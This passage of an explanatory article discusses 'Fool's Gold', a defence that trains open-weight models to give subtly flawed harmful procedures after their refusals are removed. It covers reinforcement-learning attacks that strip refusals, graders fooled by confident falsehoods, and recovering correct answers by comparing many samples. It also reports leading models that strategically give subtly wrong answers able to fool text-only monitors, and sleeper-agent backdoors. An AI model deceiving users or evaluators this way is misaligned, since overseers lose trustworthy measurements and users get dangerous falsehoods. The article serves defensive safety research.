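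### The attacker's score goes up

A collapse can warn an attacker early, but an attacker gets no such warning from measuring how willingly a *Fool's Gold* model answers. In one test, Russinovich attacked the defended Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score rewarded detailed, willing answers to harmful requests, whether or not they were correct.

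By that measure, the strongest version of the attack succeeded, raising the reward to 0.854, above the reference score for the undefended model. But over half the answers had fatal flaws, compared with about 7 to 8% when Russinovich attacked undefended models in the same way. The training had rewarded the false answers because they were as detailed and compliant as correct ones.

Published measures of harmfulness can be equally misleading. An automatic grader from StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, gave the attacked Qwen3-14B an average score of 0.74 out of 1 with the defence and 0.79 without it. Among answers scoring at least 0.5, 98% had fatal flaws with the defence, compared with 38% without it. The defended Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than the undefended version, 0.89 against 0.78, so an attacker choosing between them by score would have picked the less reliable one.

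Another benchmark awards points for what an answer contains, using checklists written by experts. Russinovich put deliberate errors into 24 high-scoring answers, and none lost a point. Researchers who rely on such tests would count an attack on a *Fool's Gold* model as a success.

Some models already behave a little like this without being trained to. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that certain leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong. These answers fooled every tested monitor that checked only the text, but probes of the models' internal activity could detect them.

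In *Fool's Gold*, the model's internal activity also reveals some of the flaws in its answers. On the attacked Qwen3-14B, Russinovich could filter out flawed answers, but only by discarding 87.5% of all answers. The filter can't supply a correct detail that the model never gave. It also needs direct access to the model's internal activity, which someone using an edited copy through a website wouldn't have.

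An attacker without a filter has to check each answer or act on it. If each answer has an independent 90% chance of failing, an attacker who tries them one by one needs ten attempts on average to find one that works, compared with 1.2 at the undefended failure rate of 19%. The attacker learns that an attempt has failed only after the time and materials are used up, and still doesn't know which detail was wrong.

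This argument depends on attempts being expensive, as they are for the chemical and biological procedures that Russinovich studied. It would be much weaker for computer code, since an attacker can run a program and see within seconds whether it works.

### Recovered answers, public copies and outside information

Even if a model is wrong most of the time, an attacker may still find the right answer by comparing many answers to the same request. Russinovich tried this with 24 requests per model and recovered a fully usable procedure for two of them (8.3%) with Qwen3-14B and fifteen (62.5%) with Qwen3.5-27B. Because the sample is so small, the true rate for Qwen3-14B could plausibly be as high as 21%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the defence makes a single answer unreliable but does little to stop an attacker who compares many.

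Someone choosing a defence therefore needs to know how much information can still be recovered, as well as the share of flawed answers. Qwen3.5-27B passed the main test with flaws in about half of its answers, yet most of the information was still recoverable.

The defence also fails if an unmodified copy of the model is public, because an attacker can use that copy. Russinovich's experiments used models that anyone can already download, as stand-ins for unreleased ones. A developer would have to apply the defence before the first release and keep the original weights secret, because a single leak would end the protection.

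The claim doesn't cover attackers who have correct information from elsewhere. In one test, unchecked outside information cut the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%. The defence would therefore be most useful for a model that can provide information attackers can't easily get elsewhere. It would lose much of its benefit if a rival released an equally capable model without the defence a few months later.

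The defence also doesn't help if someone gets the model to answer without changing its weights. In that case, 18.6% of Qwen3-14B's answers had fatal flaws, close to the 20.0% for the original model. Russinovich intended this, because a defence that also worked in the intact model would risk giving ordinary users false answers.

### What a spoiled game has in common with a false answer

*Fool's Gold* resembles the spoiled play in *Spyro*, because both let the attacker finish the job and then ruin the result. The sabotage in *Spyro* is easier to detect, because a cracker who suspects a trap can play the game to the end, and even an ordinary player eventually notices that eggs are missing. An attacker who asks a model for information they don't have can't tell whether the answer is right.

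The publisher of *Titan Quest* did not want talk of crashes, but a developer that uses *Fool's Gold* may want people to know that edited copies are unreliable, since that could discourage attackers. However, users might hear only that the model gives false answers and stop trusting the intact version as well.

A decoy often fails once an attacker knows about it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI hacking agent that correctly identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions described what to look for, and in 19% otherwise. A hacker who recognises a honeypot can leave it and look for a real computer. Someone who knows that half of a model's answers are wrong still has to work out which half, so *Fool's Gold* should lose less of its value than a honeypot does when the developer announces it.

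A mistake here is also far more serious than a spoiled game, because a flawed procedure for making something dangerous may injure the person who follows it or their neighbours.

### Errors that could make things worse

An answer can fail to do what the attacker wants and still cause an accident. In an audit of 448 answers, reviewers judged that 6.9% of those from defended models might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of those that undefended models had got wrong by themselves. Russinovich concedes that he has not shown how to produce errors that are reliably safe, and that a real deployment would need stronger independent checks on the false answers. He screened out potentially hazardous examples during the training of only one model, Qwen3.5-122B, and mostly assessed the other models afterwards.

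These figures compare kinds of wrong answer, whereas an undefended model would often have given a correct one, so they don't show that the defence increases the total danger. If the user is planning mass harm, a procedure that fails is clearly better for everyone else, even if it carries some risk of an accident. But a false procedure might be worse than the correct one if the user is a curious teenager who would never have completed the correct one. The overall effect depends on who uses edited models, which the experiments didn't examine.

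Many of those users are probably not planning an attack. WYSU (2026) reported in May that removing guardrails had recently become much easier and more popular. In WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Weidmann, a critic of the guardrails, objects that a few large companies decide what is acceptable. Someone who downloads an edited model for that reason may not know that its developer trained it to give false answers.

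The errors also spread beyond the subjects used in training. When Russinovich asked the attacked Qwen3-14B about other kinds of harm, 41% of its answers had fatal flaws, compared with 8% without the defence. A person could therefore get a false answer to a borderline question unrelated to weapons. Persuasive writing was unaffected, since it involves no procedure to get wrong.

Honest researchers could draw the wrong conclusion too. Suppose a safety institute removes a model's refusals to find out how much the model could help a terrorist. Experts who check the answers may conclude that the model knows less than it does. If the institute uses an automatic grader instead, it may overestimate how useful the attacked model is to a terrorist.

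Russinovich's answer is to warn people that edited versions may give confident falsehoods, using a notice in the model's documentation and a provenance signal, which is some indication of where a copy came from. This should work for a research institute, which can read the documentation and ask the developer for an undefended copy. It will work less well for someone who gets an edited version from a stranger, because whoever removed the refusals can also leave out the notice.

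### Shipping a model trained to deceive

The most general objection is that the developer deliberately publishes a model with hidden behaviour, which security teams normally treat as an attack. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research on finding such behaviour in open-weight models. Models with hidden behaviour are sometimes called sleeper agents because they behave normally until a trigger appears. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that other Microsoft researchers warned in November that editing as few as ten neurons could plant a harmful command in a model that still passes every evaluation.

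In *Fool's Gold*, removing the model's refusals triggers the hidden behaviour, so someone who never edits the weights should not set it off. This makes it much less of a threat to ordinary users than a trigger that a stranger can insert into a document. But a customer can't easily confirm that the hidden behaviour is limited to what the developer has declared. A good scanner for sleeper agents might flag a *Fool's Gold* model too, and the customer would then have to take the developer's word that the finding was harmless.

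Russinovich acknowledges that others could use the method to plant misleading behaviour. He is releasing the training code and tools for detecting and measuring such behaviour, but withholding the false answers and the defended models. Publishing the code helps researchers examine the defence but also makes the technique easier to copy.

Some designs are more transparent but give up some of the protection. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse clearly dangerous requests openly and, where possible, to suggest a safe alternative. This misleads nobody, but in an open-weight model, the refusal is the behavior an attacker removes.

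As a compromise, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, train models so that when an attack gets past the refusals, the answer looks harmful to an automatic judge but is of little practical use. In their example, a request for help with hate mail gets advice to use invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. People are unlikely to act on that advice, so it avoids most of the danger of a plausible error, but anyone who reads it will see that the attack has failed. SDD's irrelevant answers about coffee have the same advantage and weakness.
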